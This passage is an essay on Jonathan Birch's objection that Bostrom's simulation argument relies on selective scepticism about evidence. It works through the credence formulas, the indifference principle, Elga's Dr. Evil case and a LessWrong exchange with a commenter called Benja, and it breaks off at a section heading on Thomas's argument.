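# Jonathan Birch's selective-scepticism objection to the simulation argument

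## What does the simulation argument say, and where does it rely on evidence?

The simulation argument concerns how seriously people should take the idea that they live in a computer simulation. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) based it on scientific evidence about how powerful computers could become. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Jonathan Birch (2012; printed in *Erkenntnis* in 2013) objects that the argument relies on this evidence while setting aside equally good evidence that we are physically real. Birch calls this selective scepticism and traces it to three assumptions that cannot all be true.

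Whether the objection works depends on which evidence each step of the argument uses. Bostrom first reasons from the physics of computing to the claim that nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, unless advanced civilisations are very rare or have very little interest in running simulations. He then reasons from that claim to what each of us should believe about ourselves.

Both stages assume that a computer could be conscious. Philosophers call this assumption substrate-independence, because it says that a mind does not require one particular material, such as living neurons. Bostrom needs to assume only that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse, not that any program that behaved like a person would have them. Many philosophers would dispute even that, but Birch grants it,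 so he and Bostrom disagree about evidence and not about the nature of consciousness.

### From computing power to three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that physical law and the available materials and energy allow. Such a civilisation might use its computers to run ancestor simulations, which are simulations of its own past, or of variants of that past, with conscious people in them. Bostrom estimates how many it could run by comparing the number of operations, or elementary computer steps, that a simulation would need with the number the civilisation could perform.

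The cost is mostly the cost of brains. One estimate starts from a piece of nervous tissue that engineers have already imitated, the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, and scales up to about 10^14 operations per second for a whole brain. Another multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire and gets 10^16 to 10^17. Bostrom then takes 100 billion humans, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year, and arrives at roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (His own factors in fact multiply out to about ten times that, which changes nothing of importance.)

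Simulating the surroundings takes little computing power by comparison. A simulation need not track every particle in the universe, only enough to keep its inhabitants from noticing irregularities. The computer can leave the inside of the Earth vague, compress distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. Objections based on the computing power needed to simulate the whole universe in full physical detail therefore do not apply to the argument. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) makes this point about a recent calculation by Vazza.

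To estimate how much computing power would be available, Bostrom relies on designs that use only mechanisms physicists already understand. Eric Drexler outlined a machine the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, and Robert Bradbury estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. One such planetary computer could simulate all of human mental history in about a millionth of a second, or about fifteen millionths with the corrected multiplication and the highest estimate of the computation a brain requires. A posthuman civilisation could eventually build enormous numbers of these computers.

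Later work has done little to settle how much computing power simulating a brain would take. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second in the literature and says there is no canonical answer. In a 2020 investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. Matching performance may be easier than replicating whatever consciousness depends on. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation of a brain would need.

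The first stage of the argument still holds even if Bostrom greatly underestimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain, provided the physics is right. Suppose simulating a brain takes 10^21 operations per second, ten thousand times his highest figure. Simulating all of human history would then take about 1.5 × 10^41 operations, which the planetary computer could perform in 0.15 seconds. In a year it could run some two hundred million such simulations.

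The estimates feed into a formula for f_sim, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our technological level that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of ancestor simulations that the interested ones run. Chalmers (2022), in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, spells out the reasoning, which Bostrom leaves implicit. If an average civilisation contains H people before it becomes posthuman, then for each civilisation there are H unsimulated people and f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones, since every ancestor simulation repeats the whole population. The fraction of people who are simulated is the number of simulated people divided by the total number of people, and H cancels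 because it is a factor of both.

To see how the formula behaves, suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1), that one posthuman civilisation in a hundred cares to simulate its past (f_I = 0.01), and that each of those runs a million simulations. Multiplying the three gives 1,000, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Only one civilisation in a thousand ever simulates anybody, and yet 999 observers in a thousand live in simulations. With N in the millions or far beyond, the only way to keep f_sim well below 1 is to make f_P or f_I minute. Hence Bostrom's three alternatives, at least one of which must hold:

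- H1: f_P ≈ 0. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
- H2: f_I ≈ 0. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- H3: f_sim ≈ 1. Almost all observers with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Each of these is a substantial claim. H1 means that we will almost certainly never become posthuman, though not that extinction is near, since a civilisation could remain at our level for a very long time or collapse permanently. H2 requires advanced civilisations everywhere to converge, either because they all enforce a ban on such simulations or because practically none of their members with the means to run one still want to.

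The evidence about computers enters the argument through N, the average number of simulations an interested civilisation runs. If N is only 100 and the other two numbers stay the same, f_sim drops to about 0.09, and none of the three alternatives is true in any strong sense. So the formula alone leaves open a fourth possibility, that simulations take too much computing power for anyone to run very many, and only physics rules it out. Chalmers would list this possibility explicitly among the alternatives, along with the impossibility of conscious simulations, and he finds Bostrom's line between assumptions and alternatives fairly arbitrary.

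Bostrom has described the role of this evidence in two ways. In 2003 he introduced the survey of computing limits as "not philosophically necessary", an incentive to read on. In the *FAQ* he writes that the argument "relies crucially on non-obvious empirical premises about future technological abilities". The later description fits the formula better. (To the worry that simulated people could not trust such evidence, he replies that it need only be sound if we are not simulated.)

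The formula also had a fault. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that H cancels only if the civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that do not. For example, there might be just two civilisations. One dies out after 100 trillion people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after 100 billion and simulates its history a thousand times, which makes 100 trillion simulated people. The formula gives an f_sim of 0.998, but the true fraction is about a half.

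They offer two repairs. One is to assume that the populations of the two kinds of civilisation do not differ by an astronomical factor. They show that the argument's three-way conclusion still holds if the difference is as large as a factor of a million. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail. With a steady 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take five million generations.

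The other repair counts only people at one particular place in their history, such as the person whose birth is the billionth closest in time to the first processor to run at one megahertz. Every history that reaches that point contains exactly one such person, so it no longer matters how many people each history contains. If H1 and H2 are false, simulated histories far outnumber unsimulated ones. This version uses more information about the observer than the original did, but it is information that simulated and unsimulated people can share.

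Chalmers raises the deeper worry that posthumans might fill the universe with unsimulated beings who have human-type experiences, such as robots, or biological humans re-enacting history on other planets. The formula does not count these beings, and the argument has to assume that simulated people greatly outnumber them. Chalmers thinks considerations about physical resources make this assumption reasonable, though it is still substantive.

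### From a fraction to a credence

The second stage of the argument turns to what a particular person should believe about herself, using credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, someone who is certain a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. Cr(A | B) is the credence in A supposing B is true. SIM is the hypothesis "I am living in a computer simulation". It differs from H3, which describes the whole population of observers but not which of them I am.

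Bostrom connects the two with what he calls a bland indifference principle, BIP for short:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

According to the bland indifference principle (BIP), if someone learns that a fraction x of observers like her are simulated, and knows nothing else that bears on which kind she is, her credence that she is simulated should be x. Bostrom's main support for BIP is an analogy between being simulated and carrying a certain sequence in one's junk DNA. Suppose, to use Birch's figure, that 60% of people carry the sequence. It has no effect on anything they could observe about themselves, and they cannot tell whether they have it without a laboratory test. A person who knows this and has not been tested should have a credence of 0.6 that she carries the sequence. This holds even though the carriers lead different lives from one another and from everybody else, because nothing in those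 lives is a clue to who has the sequence.

Bostrom gives two further arguments for BIP. If everybody bet on whether they were simulated, and nearly everybody was, nearly all those who followed the principle would win. And if the simulated fraction rose through 98%, 99% and 99.9999% towards 100%, where a person could deduce that she was simulated, it would be odd for her credence to stay low all the way and then jump. Both arguments seem to me to be about someone whose only evidence is the fraction, so neither settles what she should think if she has more evidence.

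The principle is also narrower than its name might suggest, because it applies only to the question of which observer one is. It does not require people to spread their belief evenly over whatever hypotheses they are ignorant about, a policy that leads to well-known paradoxes.

Birch's objection concerns the condition on BIP, which governs a person's credence in SIM only while she has no evidence for or against it. Similarly, someone whose DNA has been sequenced should go by the result and ignore the 60%. The argument's first stage relies on a good deal of evidence about the physical world, while its second stage requires that a person have no evidence about whether she is part of that world.

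### What follows, and what Bostrom claims

Birch puts the two stages together as a constraint on credence. At least one of H1, H2 and H3 is true, so if neither H1 nor H2 is, H3 must be. A person's credence in H3 therefore has to be at least 1 − Cr(H1 or H2). Her credence in SIM has two parts, one from the case where H3 is true and one from the case where it is false:

Cr(SIM) = Cr(SIM | H3) × Cr(H3) + Cr(SIM | not-H3) × Cr(not-H3)

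The second part cannot be negative. Leave it out, put in the minimum for Cr(H3), and the result is:

Cr(SIM) ≥ Cr(SIM | H3) × (1 − Cr(H1 or H2))

BIP implies that Cr(SIM | H3) is close to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that H1 or H2 is true must therefore have a credence of about 0.3 or more that she lives in a simulation. She can keep this credence near zero only if she is nearly certain that H1 or H2 is true.

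Bostrom concludes that at least one of the three alternatives holds, not that we are simulated, and suggests dividing one's credence "roughly evenly" between them. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, therefore reads him as having a credence of about a third that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people. Thomas also notes that Bostrom's paper suggests an argument that we are probably simulated, but that Bostrom does not endorse it. In the *FAQ*, Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a figure.

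Bostrom's wording has encouraged the stronger reading. His paper's abstract states the third alternative as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", but the formula yields only H3. Chalmers points out that the abstract's version does not strictly follow. Suppose that H3 is true but a person has good reason to favour H2. Then she should not be confident that she is simulated, even though H1 and H2 are both false. She should be confident only that H1, H2 or SIM is true, and Birch's inequality preserves this distinction.

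So a person can accept every step and still think it unlikely that she is simulated. Harris takes this position in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* by defending H2. Harris argues that a posthuman civilisation could not be sure that it was not itself simulated. If it ran simulations whose inhabitants ran their own, it might overload the computers it depended on or provoke whoever controlled them to shut it down. Self-preservation would then keep nearly all such civilisations from trying. A reader persuaded enough to assign a credence of 0.95 to the claim that H1 or H2 is true would need a credence of only about 0.05 in SIM.

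## What contradiction does Birch find, and can it be defended?

Birch finds a contradiction between three assumptions about evidence:

- Good Evidence: science supports claims about the true physical limits of computation.
- Impoverished Evidence: a person's evidence supports no empirical claim that bears on SIM, such as the claim that she has two physically real hands.
- Parity of Evidence: a person knows her own physical make-up at least as well as she knows the limits of computation.

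The first stage of Bostrom's argument depends on Good Evidence, because only physics supports the claim that N, the number of simulations an interested civilisation runs, is enormous.

The second stage needs Impoverished Evidence, because BIP holds only for someone with no other evidence about whether she is simulated. Even inconclusive evidence matters. In the junk-DNA example, where 60% of people carry the sequence, suppose researchers find a pattern of freckles that 10% of carriers and 90% of non-carriers have. Carriers with the freckles make up 6% of the population, and non-carriers with them make up 36%. Someone with the freckles should therefore lower her credence that she is a carrier from 0.6 to 6/42, or about 0.14. As Birch notes, Bostrom agrees that BIP constrains a person's credences only before she has taken such evidence into account.

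Good Evidence implies that a person has good evidence about the limits of computation. Parity implies that she knows at least as much about her own physical make-up, so she also has good evidence that her hands are physically real. This contradicts Impoverished Evidence.

Impoverished Evidence needs a slightly charitable reading. If Bostrom is right, the power of computers bears on SIM, so the assumption, read literally, would contradict Good Evidence even without Parity. Birch's example of the hands suggests that he means evidence about which kind of observer one is. On that reading, the contradiction does depend on Parity.

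Parity is hard to deny, because physicists learn about the limits of computation from instruments that they build with their hands and read with their eyes. It would be odd if they could trust the results but not their belief that they have hands. Birch calls this combination "scientific realism and limb scepticism".

### How this differs from saying that the argument undermines itself

Fabien Besnard made a simpler objection in a 2004 manuscript, *Refutations of the Simulation Argument*. Our evidence about computers comes from the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, the evidence may not be accurate about the world outside it, where the real computers are. Anyone who concludes that she is simulated therefore loses her reason for thinking that simulations are numerous.

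Lim gives a blunter version in *Why we are not living in the computer simulation*. People infer physical laws from observations of reality, and simulated people have never observed reality. So anyone who cites physical laws as a reason to think she is simulated presupposes that she is not. Lim concludes that we are not in a simulation of this kind. That goes too far, because a belief can be true even if one argument for it is incoherent.

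Besnard's objection starts from the conclusion that we are simulated and works back to the evidence, so it has most force against someone who thinks she is probably simulated. Someone who is nearly sure of H1 or H2, and has a credence of only 0.05 in SIM, thinks there is at most about a one in twenty chance that a simulation has distorted her evidence about computers, and she could accept that risk. Birch's objection still applies to her in full, because she relied on BIP to arrive at the 0.05, and to do that she had to suppose that she had no evidence of being physically real.

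Bostrom's annotated list of papers, *The Simulation Argument*, describes Birch's objection as similar to the one that Bostrom's *FAQ* credits to Besnard. Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, treats the two as a single objection. Thomas lists them separately but finds the same thought behind both, that a simulated person has little information about ground-level reality, the world that is not itself simulated. The grouping is understandable because Birch needs this thought to defend Parity, but an answer to Besnard does not automatically answer Birch.

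Thomas also lists a charge of "epistemic instability", which he attributes to Crawford's *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). A belief would be unstable if holding it destroyed one's reasons for it. Crawford compares simulated people with freak observers, conscious beings that form by chance in a quantum or thermal fluctuation. On some cosmological models these vastly outnumber everybody else, so reasoning like Bostrom's would lead each of us to conclude that we are freak observers, not simulated people. Crawford thinks evidence that such beings exist is no reason to believe that one is among them. Bostrom replies that the cosmological models may be wrong, and that cosmologists now mostly use the problem to rule such models out. Crawford's conclusion, unlike Birch's, would count against BIP even for a person with no relevant evidence about herself.

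### Which assumption could Bostrom give up?

If Bostrom gave up Impoverished Evidence, which Birch thinks is false, BIP would lose its support. He would be left with the claim that H1, H2 or H3 is true, which implies nothing about anyone's credence in SIM. If he gave up Good Evidence, he could trust the physics only on the supposition that we are not simulated, which would change the form of the argument. To keep the argument as it stands, he has to deny Parity and explain how we could know more about what computers can do than about what we are made of.

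An anonymous referee suggested to Birch that the limits of computation might be the same whatever computers are made of. A person who cannot tell whether her world is physical or simulated can still see that it contains computers. They may be silicon machines or virtual machines, which exist only as programs running on other computers. If the material made no difference to how much a computer of a given size could do, she could learn limits that hold everywhere by studying the computers around her, without knowing what she herself was made of.

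Birch answers that the material does affect how fast a computer can be. Bostrom himself mentions that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than the ones in his estimates. By the same reasoning, a civilisation without suitable materials might have far less computing power. The limits also depend on the laws of physics, and simulators could give a simulation different laws from their own. Birch grants substrate-independence, but that assumption concerns whether a computation would produce experiences, not how many operations per second a kilogram of matter can perform.

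### Do computers inside a simulation set a minimum for those outside?

A more modest defence is that we can know at least the minimum computing power outside a simulation. A computer cannot run a virtual machine more powerful than itself, so whatever computing power really exists inside a simulation must exist outside it too. If a planet-sized computer in our world could simulate enormous numbers of people, the computers outside must be able to do at least as much, whatever they are made of.

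Birch replies that simulators could make powerful computers appear to exist without building them. They could simulate the experiences of a single person, in which case no virtual machine would have to run. Nobody has seen a planetary computer. People have only calculated that a civilisation could build one, and simulators could easily make those calculations come out as they do.

Bostrom in effect supports Birch on this point, since he already expects simulators to save computing power by leaving out detail that nobody inside will notice. Such a simulation can seem to its inhabitants like a world able to support vast computers, even if the machine running it is far smaller.

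Some computing is admittedly hard to fake. When a laptop finds the factors of a very large number, its user can check the answer by multiplying them. Unless the simulators picked the factors beforehand or tampered with her mind, a real computer did the work. Such checks set a minimum for how much real computing power exists, but all the computing that people have checked this way falls far short of what it would take to simulate human history even once.

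So the true limits could be higher than they appear, or much lower. Simulators might like to create people whose apparent laws of physics allow far more computation than the real ones, and might themselves need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. According to Birch, a simulated person could confidently infer only that at least one posthuman civilisation could run at least one ancestor simulation.

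Chalmers thinks we can infer more. He is answering the physicist Max Tegmark, who argued in *Our Mathematical Universe* that the computing resources that matter are those of the universe where the simulation runs, not the simulated one, and that the people inside know essentially nothing about them. Chalmers grants that this may be a problem for an argument that starts from the simulations we will create. His own version starts from the general claim that beings with human-level intelligence will be able to create simulations and will do so if they choose. He thinks evidence from our world can support this claim, because if our world can host simulations, so can any world that contains ours.

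The inference is correct but too weak for the simulation argument. If we are simulated, the world outside supports at least one simulation, which is ours. Bostrom's *FAQ* likewise says only that the underlying reality "contains at least one such simulation". But f_sim is close to 1 only if N is very large. If every civilisation becomes posthuman and runs exactly one ancestor simulation, f_sim is only 1/2. If one civilisation in a thousand runs a single simulation and the rest run none, f_sim is about 0.001.

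Chalmers can get from one simulation to very many only if our world really has the capacity to run very many, and a simulated person cannot tell whether it does. Even if our world had that capacity at first, the simulators might withdraw it. Bostrom himself suggests that they could stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, or shut them down soon after they started doing so.

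Thomas points to a further gap in the case of a person who discovers that her own world runs enormous numbers of simulations. The fraction of people who are simulated also depends on the number of unsimulated people, and she has little information about that number if she is simulated herself. The case therefore supports Birch's claim about one simulation but not the claim about very many. Chalmers does concede that, because simulations are likely to mislead, the simulation argument can easily become an argument for scepticism about some scientific knowledge.

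### Can a person doubt her place in the world but not her physics?

A better reason for denying Parity is that knowing what the world is like differs from knowing one's place in it. A lost walker can have a perfect map of the city and still not know where on it she is. Birch explains this using David Lewis's notion of a centred world, which is a possible world together with an individual in it and a time. Beliefs about the laws of physics narrow down which possible world is actual, while self-locating beliefs narrow down which individual one is and what time it is. The belief that one has two physically real hands does some of both, since it places the believer among the world's physically real, two-handed inhabitants.

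Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that people can be unsure who they are without becoming unsure what the world is like. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with experiences indistinguishable from his. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false messages. Elga thinks he should now have equal credence in being Dr. Evil and in being the duplicate, and that this gives him good reason to surrender.

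Elga supports the equal split with a case about a coin. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and they toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 0.1, and it should stay at 0.1 if he learns that he is Al. Elga's controversial claim is that it should also stay at 0.1 if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Let HA be his credence in heads and being Al, TA his credence in tails and being Al, and TD his credence in tails and being the duplicate. Then:

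HA / (HA + TA) = HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1

TA and TD are therefore equal. Since his credence in tails is 0.9, each must be 0.45, which makes HA 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is HA + TA, or 0.5.

To defend the controversial claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that Al learns nothing about the coin by waking, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular, because only someone who already accepts the equal split could justify it. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

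Parity does not require the split to be exactly equal. The important question is whether doubt about one's place can leave one's beliefs about the world intact, and Birch thinks Elga has described a case where it can. Suppose a brain in a vat in the actual world has the same experiences as a certain woman, and she knows this. She cannot tell whether she is the woman or the brain. But both live in the same world, so the same physics is true for both. If the woman learned her physics from accurate observations, and the brain has the same evidence and beliefs as she does, then the brain's beliefs about physics are justified too. Some philosophers would deny that the two have the same evidence, but Birch grants it to give Bostrom's argument its best chance. The woman can therefore keep her beliefs about physics while doubting whether she has hands.

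If the duplicate is a simulated person rather than a brain in a vat, this becomes the selective scepticism that the simulation argument requires. Parity would then be false for a principled reason.

The case depends on exact duplication. Suppose the woman knows that bananas look different to the brain, though everything else is the same. She sees yellow bananas. If she is the woman, bananas are yellow, but if she is the brain, they are not. With a credence of 0.5 in each, she should have a credence of 0.5 that bananas are yellow, so her doubt about who she is leads to doubt about the world. The same would happen to her beliefs about computers if she knew that her simulated counterpart had different evidence about them.

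Bostrom describes ancestor simulations as containing people with human-type experiences, not exact copies of unsimulated people. Birch thinks it highly unlikely that any simulated person's experiences would match those of a particular unsimulated person in every respect. An infinite universe might be an exception because, as Bostrom notes, every possible human observation may be made by someone somewhere in it. Exact duplicates would then exist, but so would people with thoroughly misleading evidence about physics, so the existence of duplicates would not show that our own evidence about computers was accurate.

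### When would selective scepticism be reasonable?

Bostrom doesn't need exact duplication, since the colour of bananas, for example, makes no difference to his argument. Birch therefore looks for a weaker condition. He says selective scepticism would be reasonable if we had reason to believe that real and simulated experiences are in general equally reliable about the limits of computation. They would have to be equally reliable about the laws of physics, the available materials and what those materials can do. A person could then trust her evidence about computers whether or not she was simulated, even if she had to doubt many other things.

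A person who suspects that she is simulated cannot simply assume that the physical laws she observes are also the simulators' laws. A civilisation that simulated its own past would presumably include its own physics, but the definition of an ancestor simulation also covers variants of the past. To judge whether her simulation is an accurate history, she would need to know what posthuman civilisations want from their simulations, and all her evidence about that comes from inside the world whose reliability is in question.

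Birch thinks we have no reason to assume that simulators would give the people they create a broadly accurate picture of physics and materials. If he is right, a person who cannot tell whether she is physically real must extend her doubts about her own hands to everything else she believes about the physical world, including how many simulations a posthuman civilisation could run.

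## Is it enough to trust the evidence only if we are not simulated?

The most common reply to Birch is that nobody needs to trust the evidence about computers unconditionally. If a person is not simulated, her evidence is sound and the simulation argument applies as before. If she is simulated, her evidence may be worthless, but SIM is true anyway. This reply replaces Good Evidence with the weaker claim that her evidence is good if she is not simulated.

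Bostrom replies to Besnard's charge that the argument undermines itself by saying that, even inside a simulation, we can know two conditional claims. If we are in a simulation, then the underlying reality permits simulations and his third alternative is true. If we are not, then the evidence about computing is accurate, and the usual reasoning makes it highly probable that at least one of the three alternatives is true. Since we either are or are not in a simulation, he concludes that at least one of the three is true.

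The third alternative changes its meaning during the argument. Bostrom words it here, as in his paper's abstract, as the claim that we are almost certainly simulated. When he supposes that we are simulated, it has to mean SIM, because one person being simulated does not make most people simulated. When he supposes that we are not, it has to mean H3, the claim that almost all observers like us are simulated. Joe Carlsmith makes the related objection that someone who supposes she is not simulated cannot then conclude that she is, so none of the credence she gives to that supposition can go to SIM.

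Chalmers answers Besnard and Birch together in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. He divides the cases differently, by whether our evidence about computing power is heavily misleading. If it is, he argues, we are probably in a simulation, since that is the most likely way for such evidence to mislead us. If it is not, the original argument applies, and we are probably in a simulation anyway. As it stands, this goes further than Bostrom does, though Chalmers makes the original argument subject to the condition that nothing, such as a shortage of computing power, prevents simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people.

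The possibility of such a shortage weakens his first case. Physicists in an unsimulated world might be wrong about what computers can do, and then the evidence would mislead people who are not simulated. Carlsmith lists more exotic possibilities, such as brains in vats and evil demons, and thinks Chalmers needs a further argument to get from "my evidence is unreliable" to "I am probably simulated".

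Carlsmith also gives an example of either-way reasoning going wrong. A woman wakes in a white room and reads a sign on which someone called Bob claims to have created nine simulated squids and one unsimulated human. He adds that the squids see a different sign, on which he lies about who is what. The woman can see that she is human. She might reason that if Bob is right about the numbers, nine in ten of his people are simulated, so she probably is too. If he is wrong about the numbers, he is lying to her, which is how he treats simulated people, so she is probably simulated in that case as well. But if everything on the sign is true, she is the unsimulated human, and if Bob is lying about the numbers, she has no reason to believe what he says about whom he lies to.

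### What the reply establishes

Birch anticipated the conditional reply. He grants, for the sake of argument, that it establishes that at least one of SIM, H1, H2 and H3 is true. SIM must be listed separately because a simulated person's world might be one of very few simulations, in which case H3 would be false.

Birch raises two objections before his main one. First, the four-way claim leaves out sceptical possibilities such as being a brain in a vat or being deceived by a demon. Bostrom would have to rule these out without ruling out SIM by the same reasoning. Birch doubts that Bostrom could, though he calls the point somewhat pedantic. Second, Birch thinks the reply removes what was new about the argument, which was supposed to start from ordinary science and lead a person with no sceptical leanings to take SIM seriously. Bostrom himself distinguishes it from brain-in-a-vat arguments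 by saying that it does not start from doubt. Without Good Evidence, it does start from doubt, and a scientific realist has little reason to accept it.

The main objection is that the four-way claim does not constrain anyone's credence in SIM. Bostrom's original three alternatives imply that if H1 and H2 are false, H3 is true. With SIM added to the list, it follows only that if H1 and H2 are false, H3 is true unless she is simulated. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that H1 or H2 is true must therefore have a credence of at least 0.3 in the conditional "if not SIM, then H3", and no longer in H3 itself. To get from there to SIM, Birch argues, Bostrom needs a new principle, BIP*:

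Cr(SIM | if not SIM, then f_sim = x) ≥ x

Where BIP supposes outright that the simulated fraction is x, BIP* supposes only that it is x provided that she is not simulated herself.

Birch tests BIP* by altering the junk-DNA case. A person hears that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably get the true figure. If she is a carrier, the real fraction could be much higher or much lower. The counterpart of BIP* would require her to have a credence of at least 0.6 that she is a carrier. Birch thinks nothing supports this. If she has no prior reason to believe that she is a non-carrier, she has no reason to trust the 60% figure, so she cannot reason from it. If she does have such a reason, she has other evidence about whether she is a carrier and should not be relying on an indifference principle.

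### The exchange with Benja

In 2013, Birch joined readers of the LessWrong forum in discussing the paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, used the conditional reply to test whether someone can consistently deny H1, H2 and SIM. By denying SIM, she accepts that her evidence about computers is good. The original argument then applies to her and implies that she is probably simulated.

A commenter called Benja went further and proved that BIP*, the principle Birch rejects, follows from BIP, which Birch accepts for a person with no other relevant evidence. The conditional "if not SIM, then f_sim = x" is false in only one situation, where she is not simulated and the fraction is something other than x. So it is true in exactly two:

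- A: f_sim = x.
- B: f_sim is not x, and she is simulated.

A and B cannot both be true. Let p be her credence in A, given that one of them is. Under A, BIP sets her credence in SIM at x. Under B she is simulated by definition, so her credence in SIM is 1. Therefore:

Cr(SIM | A or B) = xp + (1 − p) ≥ x

If x is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the result is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The lowest possible result is 0.6, when p is 1 and B drops out. The possibility that her evidence misleads her because she is simulated can only raise the result.

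The proof is correct, and together with the four-way claim it restores the constraint. Suppose the person has a credence of 0.7 that H1 or H2 is true. Her remaining 0.3 covers cases where she is simulated and cases where H3 is true but she is not simulated. If H3 means that at least 999 observers in 1,000 are simulated, BIP limits her credence in the second group of cases to at most 0.001, so her credence in SIM must be at least 0.299.

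But the altered DNA case still seems to support Birch, and some numbers show why. Suppose the true fraction of carriers is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. Researchers tell every non-carrier the true figure, and toss a coin to decide which figure to give each carrier. In a population of 100, this is who hears "60%":

| | Carriers who hear "60%" | Non-carriers who hear "60%" |
|---|---|---|
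| True fraction is 60% | 30 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| True fraction is 20% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

In total, 40 carriers and 40 non-carriers hear "60%". A person who hears it should therefore have a credence of 0.5 that she is a carrier, which is below 0.6, as Birch suspected. Benja's proof still holds. Before the researchers speak, the conditional "if I am not a carrier, the fraction is 60%" is true of all 100 people in the first population and of the 20 carriers in the second. Of those 120 people, 80 are carriers, so the conditional alone gives a credence of 0.67. Hearing the researchers say "60%" gives her more information than the conditional does, because non-carriers are more likely to hear a true report.

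### Does it matter that the evidence is accurate?

Replying to Benja, Birch accepted that the proof was valid and exposed an error in his paper, but thought that "A or B" left out part of what a person's evidence indicates. He introduced V, the proposition that her evidence about f_sim is accurate, and replaced "A or B" with "A and V, or B and not V". V is far more likely if she is not simulated. So her credence in SIM given A and V might reasonably be lower than x, and BIP does not rule this out, because it takes no account of V.

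Birch's reformulation does not work as written. V means that the true value of f_sim is the value it appears to have. Once the apparent value is x, V is true exactly when f_sim = x, so "A and V" is equivalent to A, and "B and not V" is equivalent to B. The new description of her evidence is therefore equivalent to the old one, and Benja's proof still applies. Birch's final formula also omits from its second half the condition that she is simulated. Since the fraction either is x or is not, the two halves then cover every possibility, and the formula reduces to the unconditional requirement that Cr(SIM) ≥ x. That requirement does not follow from BIP, but Bostrom never needed it.

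Benja replied differently, arguing that no new version of BIP* could rescue the paper, because Birch had shown that the old version, together with the four-way claim, was enough for Bostrom's conclusion. A person's credences already take into account everything she knows, and a conditional credence adds one supposed fact to that. If what she observes makes it less likely that she is simulated, then her credence in SIM should be below x even on the supposition that f_sim = x, so BIP itself fails.

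The DNA example supports this. Suppose the person has heard "60%" and then learns that the figure is true. Of the 70 people in her position, 30 are carriers, so her credence should be about 0.43. The original DNA principle would put it at 0.6. Her credence should be lower because every non-carrier heard a true figure, but only half of the carriers did. Birch therefore has a real objection, but it applies to the principle he was willing to grant.

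Benja also suggested that a defender of Bostrom could answer the objection by having f_sim count, among simulated people, only those whose simulations have physics that closely resembles the physics outside. BIP is then hard to dispute, and Birch's doubts become doubts about the four-way claim, where empirical questions belong. Another commenter noted that H2 would also have to change, because the evidence simulators give their people matters as well as whether they run simulations.

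Under this revision Bostrom does not need most simulations to be accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 1% of the simulated people see the true physics. That 1% outnumbers the unsimulated by ten to one, so a person whose evidence is accurate should have a credence of about 0.91 in SIM. If only one in 100,000 sees the true physics, her credence should be about 0.01. Birch holds that we have no reason to expect simulators to be truthful about physics, but to defeat the revised argument he would need a reason to expect that they almost never are.

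The same commenter derived a bound that shows how little the conditional reply requires. Let y be a person's credence, on the supposition that she is not simulated, that the simulated fraction of people in her evidential position is at least x. Then:

Cr(SIM) ≥ 1 − (1 − x)/y

BIP implies that her credence that the fraction is at least x and she is unsimulated is at most 1 − x. This same credence is at least y times her credence that she is unsimulated. If x is 0.999 and y is only 0.1, her credence that she is unsimulated can be at most 0.01. So if she assigns a one-in-ten chance to a simulation-filled future on the assumption that she is unsimulated, she must be nearly certain that she is simulated.

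### Thomas's argument from the expected ratio

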